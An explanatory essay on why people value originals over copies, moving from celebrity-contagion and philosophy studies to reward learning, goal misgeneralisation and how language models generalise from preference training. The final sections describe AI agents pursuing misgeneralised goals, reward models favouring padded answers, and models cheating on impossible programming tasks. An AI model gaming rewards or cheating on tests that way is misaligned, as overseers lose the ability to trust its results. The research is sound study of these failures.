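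Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a study of whether a copy could count as the same work. Participants read that mould had damaged a painting called "Dawn", that a gallery had hired another artist to duplicate it, and that the original no longer existed. They were more likely to deny that the duplicate was "Dawn" if the first artist had painted the original himself, and no other factor had a strong effect.

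*The Mind in the Object* offers a rival to both explanations. It reports that people value symbolic objects as expressions of a human mind, and that touch, scarcity, uniqueness and creative performance can't account for this. All three explanations depend on how the work was made, which a later copy can't share.

### Clothes that belonged to celebrities

Celebrities usually don't design or make the sweaters they own, so these sweaters provide a cleaner test of contagion. In the first experiment in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011), participants named a very moral person, a very immoral one or someone in between. Some named a celebrity and others someone they knew. They then said how much they would like to own that person's sweater, watch or gloves. The 217 people in the analysis valued the items more if the owner was moral and also if the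 owner was famous. Morality affected how much they wanted physical contact, while fame affected how much they thought other people would pay.

In the second experiment, 455 participants named a celebrity they admired or despised, and rated their willingness to buy that person's sweater compared with an identical used one. Some then learned that the sweater had been one of the celebrity's favourites, and others that the celebrity had never opened the box. The celebrity's contact with the sweater made people keener to buy it if they admired the celebrity and less keen if they despised them, but the figures in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, show that the second effect was too small to be statistically reliable. Contact had a clearer effect on how pleasant people expected the sweater to be to wear, raising it for admired owners and lowering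 it for despised ones.

People wanted the sweater more when demand from other buyers was high, regardless of who had owned it, so resale value matters too. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's "norm of authenticity" is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction that everyone has agreed on. This may explain much about prices, but it can't fully explain why people who never intend to sell prefer the original.

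In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom tried to separate the effect of resale value from that of physical contact. They asked 435 people to bid on an imaginary sweater. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*, sterilising an admired celebrity's sweater lowered bids by 14.5%, while forbidding resale lowered them by only 8.9%. Sterilising a despised celebrity's sweater raised bids by 17.2%.

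The researchers also studied real auctions of 1,297 items linked to John F. Kennedy, 288 linked to Marilyn Monroe and 489 linked to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Three people rated how much each owner had probably touched each item. The more contact they expected, the further Kennedy's and Monroe's items sold above the auctioneer's estimate, while Madoff's showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Contact made no difference for items that sold for over $10,000. These are correlations, and bidders may prefer a fork to a wall decoration for reasons other than touch.

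The evidence from children is also mixed. Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, found that children aged 5 to 11 valued things less if a famously bad owner had worn them, but a famously good owner made no reliable difference.

Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 experiments and planned one with 1,200 people. Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, approved the plan before they had collected any data. The auction study supports the contagion account, but two of the researchers who ran the 2011 experiments also ran that study.

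### The duplicating machine in the United States and India

Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies. Each person read about one object and judged how much the original and the copy were worth, how much they would like to own each, and whether each belonged in a museum. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

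| Object | US: original / copy | US gap | India: original / copy | India gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 / 39 | 37 | 70 / 57 | 13 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 / 29 | 50 | 60 / 49 | 11 (not reliable) |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 / 44 | 40 | 73 / 45 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 80 / 49 | 31 | 76 / 44 | 32 |

Indian and American participants differed reliably over the painting and the sweater, but not over the bone or the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the study with 609 people. They asked only about money, set every original's value at $10,000, and replaced Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity. Indian participants now valued the original sweater reliably more than the copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans.

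The researchers conclude that Americans care more about objects connected with a particular person because their culture is more individualistic. That is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways. The evidence is stronger that people in both countries prefer originals, and that the strength of this preference depends on the kind of history involved.

Averaging the three measures could hide a difference between respecting an object and wanting it. Frazier and Gelman showed 112 children and 119 college students pairs of authentic and non-authentic objects. At every age, participants distinguished between which object belonged in a museum and which one they wanted to have.

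A difference in score between an original and its copy also doesn't show that people evaluate the two independently. Each copy in the table received between 36% and 82% of its original's score. If people learned that the moon rock was dangerously radioactive, they would presumably think less of the exact copy too.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something of greater value. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount or type of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Someone might value an old library in the first way without ever having visited it, and her own battered dictionary in the second.

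Suppose an old building has a value of 10, a possible replacement has a value of 12, and the bias adds 5 to whichever one exists. We should keep the old building, because 15 is more than 12. If the other building had been there first, we should keep it instead, because 17 is more than 10. Enough extra value can outweigh the bias, so a replacement worth 16 would justify demolishing the old building.

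This conflicts with maximising consequentialism, the view that we should always bring about the most value we can. Sass (*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, 2021) observes that consequentialists can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old building is then worth 15. One difficulty is that the replacement will also be historic one day, and a consequentialist who looks far enough ahead may have to count that future value too.

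A blunter objection, made in *Against Conservatism About Value*, is that Cohen's view is a theoretical version of status quo bias, the common error of favouring the existing state of affairs merely because it exists. But Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that this bias can be rational. If rationality depends only on a person's own preferences, it is hard to say what is wrong with preferring to keep things. If it depends on what is really valuable, existing things of value may deserve some priority.

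It's still unclear why people would value one particular thing and not its duplicate. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations, which are that existence itself matters, that valuing something involves wanting to preserve it, and that destroying a valuable thing affects that thing itself. He finds problems with the first two and thinks the third can solve them. On the third, if we demolish a building and put up a splendid new one, the new building does nothing for the old one.

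### Why love doesn't move to a better match

Suppose Anna loves Ben and says it's because he is funny and kind. If those qualities are her whole reason, she has just as much reason to love an exact duplicate of Ben, and more reason to love someone funnier and kinder. Robert Nozick argued in "Love's Bond" (1989) that being willing to "trade up" to such a person is incompatible with love. But if Ben's qualities are irrelevant, it's hard to see why she loves him rather than anyone else.

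In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that Anna's reason for loving Ben is her relationship with him. She doesn't have that reason to love the funnier stranger, because he isn't her husband. This also explains why strangers who find Ben just as funny have no reason to love him as she does, and why her love can survive if he stops being funny.

One objection is that people fall in love before they have a relationship, and sometimes never get one. Another is that the answer makes Anna's love about the relationship when it should be about Ben. If she runs into a burning house to save him, she is presumably thinking about him and not about their marriage. A third is that some long relationships with cruel partners give nobody a reason to go on loving. Kolodny can reply that only relationships worth valuing count, but whether a marriage is worth valuing depends partly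 on what the people in it are like, so their qualities matter again.

A related answer is that love depends on shared history. Ben's duplicate might seem to remember the honeymoon, but he wasn't there. This explains why love doesn't pass to the duplicate at once. But suppose someone secretly replaced Ben with the duplicate ten years ago, after five years of marriage. Anna now has more history with the duplicate than with Ben. If history is what counts, she may have more reason to love the duplicate, though she would probably feel that someone had robbed her of her husband. Perhaps she has reason to love both, which seems right, but then history doesn't settle whom she should choose if Ben comes back.

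Parents of identical twins have the same kind of relationship with both children and much the same history, and may love them equally. But neither child could replace the other. Ranking the twins equally doesn't show that they are irreplaceable, because two interchangeable forks would also rank equally.

### Counting history as a property

Defenders of property-based preference can reply to all these cases that the original has a property its copy lacks. The original goblet, for example, once belonged to the Queen. The two goblets therefore differ in their salient properties, so someone can prefer the original without breaking the rule that people are indifferent between things with the same salient properties.

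*Transforming Celebrity Objects* reports that after someone altered a celebrity's possession, people valued it more than an ordinary one only if it contained material that the celebrity had touched. They seem to have thought of the celebrity's essence as a residue, which an exact copy in new material wouldn't have.

The reply also predicts where changes in value should spread. Suppose a collector values a goblet at 20 for its silver, 30 for having belonged to the Queen and 10 for being this very goblet. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens if an experience with the original changes one of the values.

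| What changes | Original | Perfect copy | Another of the Queen's silver goblets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Wine tastes of metal, so silver falls to 5 | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| Guests mock it, so royal ownership falls to 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| She tires of this one, so being this very goblet falls to 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

If someone stops caring about royal ownership, they will value other royal goblets less, even ones that look quite different, but their view of the copy won't change. Much of the evidence about celebrities may fit this pattern. A bidder who wants something Kennedy touched could be equally happy with another of his forks, so she doesn't value one particular thing in Cohen's sense. The reply therefore lets us keep the idea that evaluations spread through shared properties, as long as we include properties that nobody can see, such as who once owned an object.

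The last row differs from the others because only one object can ever have the property of being this very goblet. If we allow such properties, item-by-item valuation also counts as property-based, and the emptiness problem returns.

A detailed enough history will pick out a single object, even if we allow only properties that a second object might share, such as royal ownership. But a unique history doesn't always matter to people. Every paper clip has one, and hardly anyone values a paper clip for it. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* points out that everything is in some sense irreplaceable, and that authenticity should be where we start evaluating an object, not where we stop.

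So the reply needs an account of which histories matter. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain properties of things directly justify conserving them, which would avoid any appeal to the status quo. Psychological evidence that people care about touch doesn't settle whether they should. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if contagion effects are rooted in magical thinking, they don't always lead us to misjudge art.

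Even a good account of how history affects attachment might not explain how parents value each of their twins, or perhaps how children value their blankets. Hood and Bloom offered each child a supposed copy that lacked the original's history, so a child who refused it could have been attached to that history or to that particular blanket. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to find a child who has slept every night with two identical blankets and ask whether one could replace the other.

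## How reward learning spreads value from one option to another

A computer program that learns from reward can give two options different values only if it represents them differently. Similarly, a child can prefer one of two identical blankets only if something about them, such as where each has been, lets her tell them apart. The way the program represents options also determines how far a change in the value of one spreads to others, and for simple programs we can calculate exactly how far.

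The calculation uses the prediction error, d, which is the reward the program receives minus the value it predicted, and the learning rate, a, which sets how much of that error the program corrects.

### Separate values and shared features

Psychologists often use a baseline model that keeps a table of separate values. In *Learning and Generalization under Ambiguity* (2012), people guessed "purple" or "blue" for each of several individuals, and in the baseline model, learning about one individual doesn't affect guesses about the others. Value can still spread between the two guesses about the same individual. People knew that exactly one was right, so in the model a wrong "purple" raises the value of guessing "blue".

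Shared-feature learning replaces the table with a list of weights. The program describes option x by the numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, which record how much of each feature x has, and calculates its value as

V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This is the additive formula for utility again, except that the program learns the weights. It moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Raising wₖ by a small amount raises V(x) by xₖ times that amount, so the rule adds a × d × xₖ to each weight wₖ. If x lacks a feature, xₖ is zero and that feature's weight doesn't change.

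The program uses the same weights for every other option, y. Its value therefore changes by

a × d × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)

The sum in brackets is the dot product of the two lists of features. Suppose x has the features (1, 1, 0) and y has (1, 0, 1), so they share the first feature and each has one that the other lacks. If a = 0.1 and d = 10, an experience with x raises the first two weights by 1 each and doesn't change the third.

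| Option | Features | Dot product with x | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | +2 |
| y | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | +1 |
| An option that shares nothing with x | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| An option opposite to x on the first feature | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The last row could describe a program that codes hot dishes as 1 and cold ones as −1, so that a good hot dish lowers its estimates for cold ones. People can learn this way too. *Reinforcement learning with associative or discriminative generalization across states and actions* (2022) used a task whose structure encouraged people who revised one estimate to revise others in the opposite direction. The model that best described their behaviour used a single prediction error to update estimates for the situation and action they had experienced and for others they had not. Some of the contrast effects psychologists find might arise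 this way, without deliberate comparison.

A table is the special case of the formula in which each option has one feature of its own and no others, so the dot product of any two different options is zero. The dot product plays the same role as similarity in case-based decision theory, but the program doesn't have to store past cases, because their effects are already in the weights.

The rule also divides the blame for a bad meal among its ingredients, which the additive formula alone can't do. A diner who learns by this rule blames the mushrooms and the cream in a disappointing risotto equally because she codes both as 1, even though nothing about the meal shows that an equal split is correct.

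The program can learn different values for two similar options if they differ in some feature and it tries them both. Suppose x's reward is consistently 10 higher than the program first expected. With repeated experience of x alone, x's value rises by 10 and y's rises by 5. If the program then tries y and finds that its reward hasn't changed, it lowers the weights of y's features, including the one y shares with x, so x's value falls too low. But if the program keeps trying both, the weight of the shared feature eventually rises by about 3.3, the weight of x's own feature rises by about 6.7, and the weight of y's own feature falls by about 3.3. The value of x is then up by 10, and the value of y is back where it started.

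### What neural networks add

In the linear case, somebody has to choose the features in advance. A neural network can start from raw input, such as the pixels of a picture, and learn its own features while it learns their values. For small steps, a similar formula still holds approximately:

change in V(y) ≈ a × d × (∇V(x) · ∇V(y))

Here ∇V(x) lists how much V(x) would change per unit change in each of the network's weights. Two options affect each other if their values depend on the same weights, even if the options share no input.

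A tiny network can show this. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights u₁ and u₂, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a third weight, c. If u₁ = u₂ = 1 and c = 2, the options (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each worth 2. Suppose (1, 0) gives a reward 10 higher than expected and a = 0.01. Then u₁ rises from 1 to 1.2 and c rises from 2 to 2.1. This raises the value of (1, 0) to 2.1 × 1.2 = 2.52 and the value of (0, 1) to 2.1. The value of (0, 1) rises because the network uses c for both options. In the linear case it wouldn't have changed, since the two options share no features.

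If u₂ had been zero, the value of (0, 1) would have been zero before and after. How far value spreads in a network therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and it changes during training. This makes it hard to use the appearance of two options to predict how much they will affect each other. Something similar may happen in brains, since *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (2018) cites good evidence that experience with unpleasant outcomes changes how the sensory cortex represents the things that predict them.

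### Do people learn like the table?

In *Generalization of value in reinforcement learning by humans*, Wimmer, Daw and Shohamy (2012) asked people in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly among four options. The options came in pairs, and although nobody told the participants, the chances of reward for the two options in a pair tended to rise and fall together. Someone who learned each option's value separately, as in the table, would update only the value of the option she had just chosen, while someone who had picked up the connection would also update the value of its partner.

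Wimmer and colleagues found that a model that also updated the value of the chosen option's partner explained people's choices better than one that didn't. It also better explained activity in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward. Participants therefore seem to have learned about options they hadn't just chosen, even though only the pattern of rewards connected the options.

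People can also learn what visible features are worth. In *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* (2024), participants accepted or rejected items whose rewards depended on their features. Accuracy in the first ten trials of a block was 51% or 52% in all three samples, which is close to chance. By the last ten trials it was 67% and 74% in two samples of 50 people and 75% in a replication with 138. Participants accepted at least 85% of items at first, which was a sensible way to find out what the items were worth, and 58% to 64% by the end. They also learned more easily from features that changed slowly.

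Wang and Rehder, in *Multi-attribute Decision-making is Best Characterized by an Attribute-Wise Reinforcement Learning Model*, likewise conclude that people learn values for attributes. But Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, found that people switch between reusing something they have learned as a whole and combining parts learned in different places. Reusing the whole helps only if the new situation is similar in every respect that matters.

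### Value that spreads through memory

A circle and a photograph of a face have almost no features in common, but someone who has seen them together may connect them. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, tested whether value can spread along such a connection. Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions* reports that 28 people took part, all in a brain scanner. Bownds (2012), in *Mechanism of unconscious internal bias in our choices*, describes the three stages:

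1. Participants saw a series of pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed a face, a scene or a part of the body, and the other was a circle image. The participants' task was to spot pictures that were upside down, so they had no particular reason to memorise the pairs.
2. The circles then appeared without their partners. Money followed half of them, and a neutral outcome followed the others.
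3. Participants chose between two circles, or between two of the other pictures, for a chance to win money. They didn't learn the results until the end.

In the last stage, people tended to choose the faces, scenes and body parts whose circles had earned money, although those pictures had not appeared in the stage with rewards. This is transfer in the strict sense, because the researchers directly changed the value of only the circles.

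The scans suggest that the value spread during the second stage, when only the circle was on the screen. Different parts of the visual system respond especially to faces, scenes or bodies. In cases where people later showed the bias, the part that responds to the missing picture's category had been active during that stage. If the circle brought the face to mind just as the money arrived, the face was in effect one of the features present, and shared-feature learning would raise its weight along with the circle's.

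This fits the theory that people merge related memories while learning. A rival theory holds that they store the memories separately and combine them only when they have to choose. Taylor and colleagues hoped to decide between these theories but came to think that both are probably right. They add that merging can make people confuse what they inferred with what they experienced, so a participant might believe she had seen the face earn money.

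Wimmer and Shohamy found that activity in the hippocampus predicted the bias, but that alone doesn't show that the spread depends on the hippocampus. *The hippocampus is critical for value based decisions guided by dissociative inference* provides stronger evidence. It reports that the hippocampus is critical when people have to infer an item's value from its links with other items, but isn't required for learning directly which items bring a reward.

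However, *How glitter relates to gold* (2012) found that value spread less between similar items in people whose striatum and hippocampus had a stronger functional connection. The two findings are compatible if the hippocampus mainly keeps track of specifics, though this is a guess. Remembering exactly which face went with a circle would let value pass between them, while remembering exactly which item earned the money would stop value from passing to a lookalike.

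### Searching among many options

In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) had people choose among up to 121 options a limited number of times. Options close together tended to give similar rewards, so finding a good one was a reason to search nearby.

The model that described people well had two parts. The first was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the reward of an untried option from the rewards of options already tried, giving more weight to closer ones. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which is greatest far from anything the person has tried. The second part adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one option has a predicted reward of 50 and an uncertainty of 5, and another has a predicted reward of 45 and an uncertainty of 20. If the bonus is half the uncertainty, they score 52.5 and 55,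 so the person tries the second option despite its lower predicted reward. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Humans and Machines Navigate Complex Situations* calls this bonus simulated "curiosity".

Wu and colleagues also found that people tended to generalise too little, as if nearby rewards were less alike than they really were. This sometimes helped, possibly because someone who generalises too widely will dismiss a whole area after one poor result and miss a good option there.

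Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a person could infer the value of a new option from others in the same setting, even when it has nothing obvious in common with them. In their hierarchical Bayesian approach, a learner estimates both the value of each option and how good options in that setting generally are. If a diner rated four dishes at a restaurant between 70 and 80, she can expect to rate a fifth about 75, even if it has none of the same ingredients. This could explain why a badly made risotto might slightly lower her rating of a lemon tart.

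### Trusting strangers

FeldmanHall, Dunsmoor and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus generalization as a mechanism for learning to trust*, had people learn from experience how trustworthy certain partners were and then decide whether to trust strangers. Participants distrusted strangers who looked like an untrustworthy partner, even though the resemblance was implicit. During these choices, the pattern of activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, was similar to the pattern when they were learning about the original partners.

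People already have opinions about faces, so *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training* (2021) used Greebles, artificial figures that come in families. In the first experiment, 40 people saw one family behave in a trustworthy way and another in an untrustworthy way. This kind of brief training produced first impressions of new Greebles that looked like the old ones.

Trust may also spread further from some partners than from others. *Trust over repeated interactions* (2026) reports that members of an ethnic majority generalise more from dealing with partners of a different ethnicity. This may be because people give a shared feature such as ethnicity more of the credit or blame for an outcome when it stands out, and members of a majority may hardly notice ethnicity in one another.

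### Learning to turn down a generous offer

People in these studies learned what would benefit them, but Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, tested whether people would pick up a preference that costs them money. They used the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum and neither player gets anything if the receiver rejects the offer. Receivers often reject offers that give them too little, but seldom reject a split that gives them too much, such as 30:70, where the proposer keeps 30 cents and the receiver gets 70.

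Each of the two experiments had 200 participants. They first played as receivers, then made decisions for another receiver, called the Teacher, and finally played for themselves again. After each decision for the Teacher, they found out what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher disliked unfair offers in either direction, while for the other half, the Teacher objected only to offers that gave the receiver less than the proposer.

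In the first experiment, participants with the stricter Teacher became more likely to reject generous offers made to themselves, by about 9 percentage points for 30:70 offers and 12 points for 10:90 offers. Participants whose Teacher accepted such offers showed no reliable change.

The second experiment tested whether participants would apply what they had learned to other offers. This time, they never found out what the Teacher thought of the most unequal offers, 90:10 and 10:90. Those with the stricter Teacher rejected more and more 10:90 offers on the Teacher's behalf (p < 0.001), although they had learned only that the Teacher disliked 30:70 offers. The other group showed no reliable change.

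The evidence is less clear for the choices that participants later made for themselves. Among those with the stricter Teacher, the rejection rate for 10:90 offers rose by about 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.060). In the other group, it fell by about 6 points (p = 0.035). As with the two groups of diners, the relevant measure is the difference between the changes, which is about 12 points with a standard error of roughly 4. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger than the first p-value suggests. Participants with the stricter Teacher also rated 10:90 offers as less fair than before, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale.

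Zhang and colleagues explain the spread with a standard formula for the value of accepting an offer:

U = offer − α × (shortfall below 50) − β × (excess above 50)

The weight α measures how much the Teacher minds getting less than half, and β measures how much the Teacher minds getting more than half. If the Teacher rejects 70 cents, then 70 − 20β must be below zero, so β is more than 3.5. That makes 90 cents worth less than 90 − 40 × 3.5 = −50, so the Teacher will reject that too. But rejecting 90 cents doesn't imply rejecting 70, because it only requires β to be more than 2.25, and with β at 3 the Teacher would still accept 70. Transfer between two options can therefore be stronger in one direction than the other. The dot product can't capture this difference because it is the same whichever option comes first.

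A model that inferred α and β from the feedback fitted people's decisions for the Teacher better than models that learned the value of accepting and rejecting separately for each kind of offer. This is strong evidence that people didn't learn each offer's value separately, because they would then have learned nothing about offers without feedback. It is weaker evidence that they were working out what the Teacher cared about, because the comparison didn't include a simpler model that treated inequality as a shared feature. Such a model would also have generalized from 30:70 to 10:90 offers.

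### When two features always occur together

Learning from shared features goes wrong most easily when a feature that matters always appears in training with one that doesn't. Suppose a program always finds a coin beside a wall and receives a reward of 10 each time. If it represents the coin and the wall as features with a value of 1 each, both weights rise from zero to 5. Any other two weights that add up to 10 would fit the training data equally well.

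The split also depends on how the program represents the two features. If it codes the coin as 1 and the wall as 3, perhaps because the wall is bigger, the wall's weight rises three times as fast as the coin's. The weights end up at 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall, so the coin contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the total and the wall 3 × 3 = 9. The program's predictions are perfect as long as the two stay together, but if someone moves the coin away from the wall, the program values the wall nine times as much as the coin, even if the designers meant every reward to be for the coin.

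Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this kind of failure experimentally in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

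Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would instead have failed by losing its skills. The agent got the reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward itself wasn't at fault.

The agent still picked up many coins because they were often in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may owe this small difference to being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Counting coins would therefore have been a misleading way to judge what the agent was pursuing.

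The researchers also examined the values the agent had learned. The agent had two parts, a "critic" that estimated how good each situation was and an "actor" that chose moves and learned from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. An observer inferring the agent's values from its choices would have concluded that it valued going right, even though its own value estimates favoured stopping at the wall.

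Other games in the same paper separated different features. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training gave no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the way the network learns. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. After training where keys were scarce, it was tested where they were plentiful, and it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys, which were originally valuable only as a means of opening chests.

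More varied training can prevent these failures. In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more often when 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. The program with the coin and the wall shows why a few such cases can be enough. If it sometimes finds a coin with no wall and still receives 10, the only weights that fit all its experience are 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and showed that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of a level later found them anywhere.

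A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. As the researchers widened the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the area was quite large. Designers also have to know which features to separate. A designer who suspects that an agent is heading for the wall can easily move the coin, but a complex task has many features that occur together, and Langosco and colleagues do not determine which of them an agent is most likely to learn to pursue.

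## What language models carry from trained cases to new ones

People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a language model might give. Its behaviour everywhere else depends on what it carries over from the judged cases. Many more features occur together in those cases than just a coin and a wall.

Developers usually train a model on people's preferences in two steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer x a score r(x).
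2. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In step 1, the developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the comparisons as well as possible through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For example, if A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer A 88% of the time. This is Luce's rule again, with v = e^r.

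Evaluations can transfer in both steps. The reward model scores answers that nobody has judged, and the language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so training also changes its answers to questions that weren't in the training data. Either step can go wrong. Suppose people always preferred the more accurate of two answers, but that answer was also always longer. The reward model could fit their choices by rewarding length, and the language model would then learn to pad its answers.

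Developers can also train a language model without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs themselves, and supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples of good answers.

### Following a value or a surface feature

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. An AI assistant that has watched these choices might recommend any doctor who explains things well or only family doctors, because the choices fit both policies.

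The benchmark puts language models in the assistant's position. It combines 11 values, such as justice and avoiding harm, with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal language. In the examples, a user might always choose a formal AI tool that avoids harm over an informal one that is just. The test question swaps the surface features, so the user must choose between an informal tool that avoids harm and a formal one that is just. A model will predict the informal tool if it has picked up the value, and the formal one if it has picked up the surface feature.

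The models saw 5, 20 or 40 examples before each question. Across nine models and 104,725 answers, they followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model was reliably below 50%. In follow-up experiments, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, or told them outright to go by the deeper value. The table shows how often each model followed the value.

| Model | Ordinary question | Reasoning step by step | Told to go by the deeper value |
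|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models did no better overall. In three of five pairs of models from the same family, the smaller model followed the value more often. The average gap was 7 percentage points.

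More examples didn't help either. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. That isn't surprising, because every example ties the value to the same surface feature, so adding more doesn't help to tell them apart. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, improved when a few levels separated the coin from the wall.

The researchers checked their materials with people. Participants who rated preferences as deep or shallow agreed with the researchers' labels about 70% of the time, or 90% for the surface features included in the benchmark. A second group learned which value a user preferred and predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. A third group matched each intended pairing of value and surface feature to the right option in 98% of 210 trials.

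The options therefore express the values. But the researchers told the last two groups what the values were, while the models had to infer them from the examples. When the researchers gave models the same help as those participants, the models were highly accurate too. We don't know how well people would do at the models' task. They might also rely on formality if it were the most obvious difference between the tools.

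The 30% figure is good evidence that these models pick up surface features more readily than values, but it doesn't show that this was a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable. The models more clearly fell short when the prompt told them to follow the value, because they still did so only 33% of the time.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave quite differently. The benchmark also involves no training. The models read examples in a prompt and predict somebody else's choice, so a model could conclude that a user cares about formality without becoming more formal itself. To find out how a model's own behaviour carries over to new cases, researchers have to change its training.

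### Good behaviour in one subject

For the 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write conversations that each combined one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or fairness, with one of 12 subjects, such as health, law or engineering. In one, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In this case, the assistant should plainly retract the claim, avoid inventing another citation and offer only claims the user can check.

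The researchers then gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning. The control model trained only on standard data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of the standard data with these conversations and rewarded answers that met the criteria.

On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.406 and the second 0.607. The researchers also compared the models on 53 tests that other people, or other teams at OpenAI, had built for different purposes, such as detecting deception or cheating on programming tasks. The second model did better on 44 of these tests, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. It was reliably better on 30 and reliably worse on 3.

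Some of these tests covered the same subjects as the training, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model whose 5% contained only health conversations. It beat the model with standard training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, reliably so on 14, and was reliably worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. One test used programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and the score for not cheating on them rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The gain on a more general test of misaligned behaviour was only 3.7 points, which could be due to chance. In the opposite experiment, a model whose 5% excluded health and science still improved on tests about health.

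This is strong evidence of transfer, because the researchers changed only the health data. To check whether the conversations alone were responsible, they also trained another model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It didn't reliably improve on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for good behaviour improved on seven. The transfer therefore depended on what the researchers rewarded, not just on what the conversations were about.

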